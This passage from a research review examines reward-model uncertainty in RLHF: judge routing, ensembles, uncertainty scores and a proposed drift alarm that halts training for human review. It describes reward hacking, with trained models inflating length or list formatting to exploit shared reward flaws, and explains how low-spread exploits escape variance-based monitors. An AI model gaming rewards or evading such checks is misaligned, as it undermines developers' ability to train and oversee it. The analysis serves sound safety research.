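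Some of the gain may come from identifying difficult subjects rather than individual errors. The reward model was right on only 60% of maths pairs and 54% of coding pairs, so sending all maths and coding pairs to R1 might also do well. Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison or the number of R1 calls per subject.

Distance also misses errors on familiar-looking material. On the hardest third of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. R1 alone was right 78.9% of the time. Sending 44.1% of all pairs to R1 raised accuracy on this third to 65.3%, which still left about 40% of the gap between the two models.

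### Small gains in the trained models

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with each kind of routing. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Routing | Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| By uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
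| At random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| By uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| At random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| By uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| At random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing in all six comparisons in the table, which is encouraging. But each Arena-Hard score has an interval of roughly two points either way, and the intervals overlap. Sending 6.4% of pairs to R1 at random made the trained model 1.6 points worse on Arena-Hard than sending none, although R1 is the better judge. That drop is probably due to chance, and it is almost as large as the 1.7 points that the best routed model gained.

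### What ensembles of reward models miss

The more common measure of a reward model's uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the reward. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They started with five versions of a base model, each pretrained with a different random seed, and trained each version on human labels for the task five times, again with different seeds. These reward models output only a score and are not generative judges.

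The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but they diverged on outputs selected for high reward. Two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Summaries selected by averaging the scores of five models with different pretraining beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from the mean made little further difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging and not from using the spread as a warning.

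The remaining failures were habits that every ensemble member rewarded. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with 8% of the human-labelled answers. When training rewarded quality, summaries doubled in length. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move the outputs far from the labelled data. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples in that data, but far from the data they may all extend the same pattern in the same direction. If slightly longer summaries won slightly more often in the labelled examples, every member may give a very long summary a high score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which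 training converges on the model that is best according to the biased average as an ensemble with a shared bias grows.

Reward models can disagree widely without their disagreement predicting error. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report that when ten reward models scored the same response, the variance of their scores averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. That is a standard deviation of about two points, on a scale where a response with a two-point lead normally has an 88% chance of being preferred. The gaps between good and bad responses also varied across models, so the scores differed by more than a constant.

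Banerjee and colleagues call the ten models independently trained, but their appendix describes ten small output layers on a single frozen model. These layers share everything the frozen model has learned, including its mistakes, so their variance probably understates how much separate models would disagree. The researchers also did not check whether responses with higher variance had more scoring errors.

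*RewardUQ* (2026) did compare uncertainty with human preferences. It tested four methods: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the model, and a Bayesian output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, much as in the method of Xu and colleagues. Each method gives a reward and a range around it. A preference counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses do not overlap. The score rewards confident correct preferences and penalizes confident wrong ones:

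score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Here w is the model's accuracy, and CT and CF are the fractions of all pairs on which it is confidently right and confidently wrong. A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 60% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.58. If it were confident on every pair, it would score 0.40.

The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of three training sets. The starting model often mattered more than the uncertainty method, and methods that keep the underlying model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained to score responses. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence. *RewardUQ* did not train any language models with the resulting rewards, so a higher score in its tests may not mean less reward hacking.

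### Reasoning at length only when short answers disagree

A generative reward model can also respond to uncertainty by reasoning for longer. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) first sample five short answers. If at least four agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it generates several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. The five runs use different sampling settings, such as different temperatures, so their disagreement is close to sampling spread but not identical.

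Five votes give only a rough signal, and an error that the model repeats every time would always skip the long reasoning.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% of items skipped it. The table shows what each part of the system contributed.

| System | Accuracy | Computation per item | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.4% | 15.7 trillion operations | 2.2 s |
| Always reasons at length | 75.2% | 23.4 trillion | 3.4 s |
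| Majority vote in place of the scoring model | 72.8% | 15.9 trillion | 2.2 s |

By these figures, selective reasoning saved 33% of the computation and 35% of the time, but the paper's text gives savings of 49% and 62%. The paper also reports the same 78.4% accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, so the results need checking.

The gain in accuracy is plausible, because long reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. But Xue and colleagues do not report how often the answers that skipped reasoning were wrong, which would show whether agreement among short answers is a safe reason to stop. The efficiency test also used maths problems with known answers, not judgments of another model's output.

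### Four responses to a doubtful score

Suppose a bad response gets a high score, and the system has some sign that the score is unreliable. The effect on training depends on how the system handles that score.

| Response | Effect on the bad response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower its weight | Training still encourages it, but less | Good examples with doubtful scores also count for less |
| Skip it | Training neither encourages nor discourages it | The example is lost |
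| Buy a better label | Training discourages it, if the new label is right | A stronger judge or a human for each doubtful item |
| Stop the run | No further training until people have looked | Idle computers and staff time |

Banerjee and colleagues tested a version of the first by multiplying the usual penalty for drifting from the original model by the variance of the reward. In 80 runs of each kind with GPT-2 and the ten-layer ensemble, 29% of the ordinary runs ended with a worse model than the original, compared with 5% of the variance-weighted runs. The average reward was about the same in both.

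Part of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall, since the variance was usually well above 1. A control with an equally strong but uniform penalty would show whether it does. In other experiments, Gemini or DeepSeek gave a range of plausible scores, and Banerjee and colleagues took the midpoint as the true reward. This definition would count a judge with a systematic error as correct, so those experiments tested only protection against random error.

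*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when an ensemble or a group of simulated annotators disagrees. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in simple grid worlds and simulated robots. The method relies on an explicit assumption that the reward's error is larger where uncertainty is larger, but the shared error patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate this assumption.

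Getting a better label is the only one of the four options that can correct the direction of a wrong training update during the run. However, the system still has to identify which labels to request, and spread, distance and ensemble disagreement can all be low for a flaw that the reward model learned from its training data.

### What an alarm based on average spread would need

None of these training experiments paused a run for human review. RewardUQ lists earlier uses of reward uncertainty, including penalties, filtering, cautious objectives and choosing what to label, but not stopping a run. The design below therefore relies on standard quality-control methods and is untested for this purpose.

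Suppose the system takes 200 fresh responses at each check, has the judge score each one several times, and averages the variances. That average needs a baseline. A constant one would probably fail, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement among reward models grew as ordinary training went on. Sampling spread may also change during a healthy run. A better baseline is the average from the same stage of earlier runs that humans have checked, with the same judge, prompt and temperature. Scoring one fixed set of responses at every check would show whether the judge itself has changed, for example because its supplier updated it.

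The next requirement is a test for drift. If the variance averages 0.40 and has a standard deviation of 0.50 across responses, the average of 200 has a standard error of about 0.035. A simple rule stops the run when the average is more than three standard errors from the baseline. A cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes sooner:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the number of standard errors above the baseline at check t, and the alarm goes off when C exceeds 5. A second sum tracks falls below the baseline. If the checks are independent and the baseline is exact, this method detects a lasting shift of one standard error after about 10 checks, compared with about 44 for the simple rule.

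The developer must also decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Over 100 checks, the simple rule has a 24% chance of stopping a healthy run at least once. A limit of about 3.5 standard errors reduces that chance to 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. Successive checks are not fully independent, so the developer should measure the false-alarm rate on past runs.

Even a good drift test can miss an exploit if the judge's scores for it have no spread. If 5% of responses use such an exploit and the others do not change, the average variance falls from 0.40 to 0.38, about half a standard error. The fall reaches three standard errors only when roughly a quarter of responses use the exploit. An alarm triggered only by increases would never go off, and the judge would seem to be getting more reliable.

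Humans therefore need to check some responses with low spread and high reward, because these strongly influence the update and the alarm doesn't flag them. Suppose the judge is normally wrong on 5% of such responses. If reviewers read 50 at a checkpoint and stop the run when the judge was wrong on seven or more, they would stop a run with no exploit about 1% of the time. If an exploit had raised the error rate to 20%, they would catch it 90% of the time.

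After a stop, the developer could label new responses, retrain the reward model and continue. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated a similar loop on a fixed schedule, with a stronger reward model in place of human labellers. The retrained reward models became harder to exploit, especially when they were trained on the labels from all rounds. Most methods gained less after the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth.
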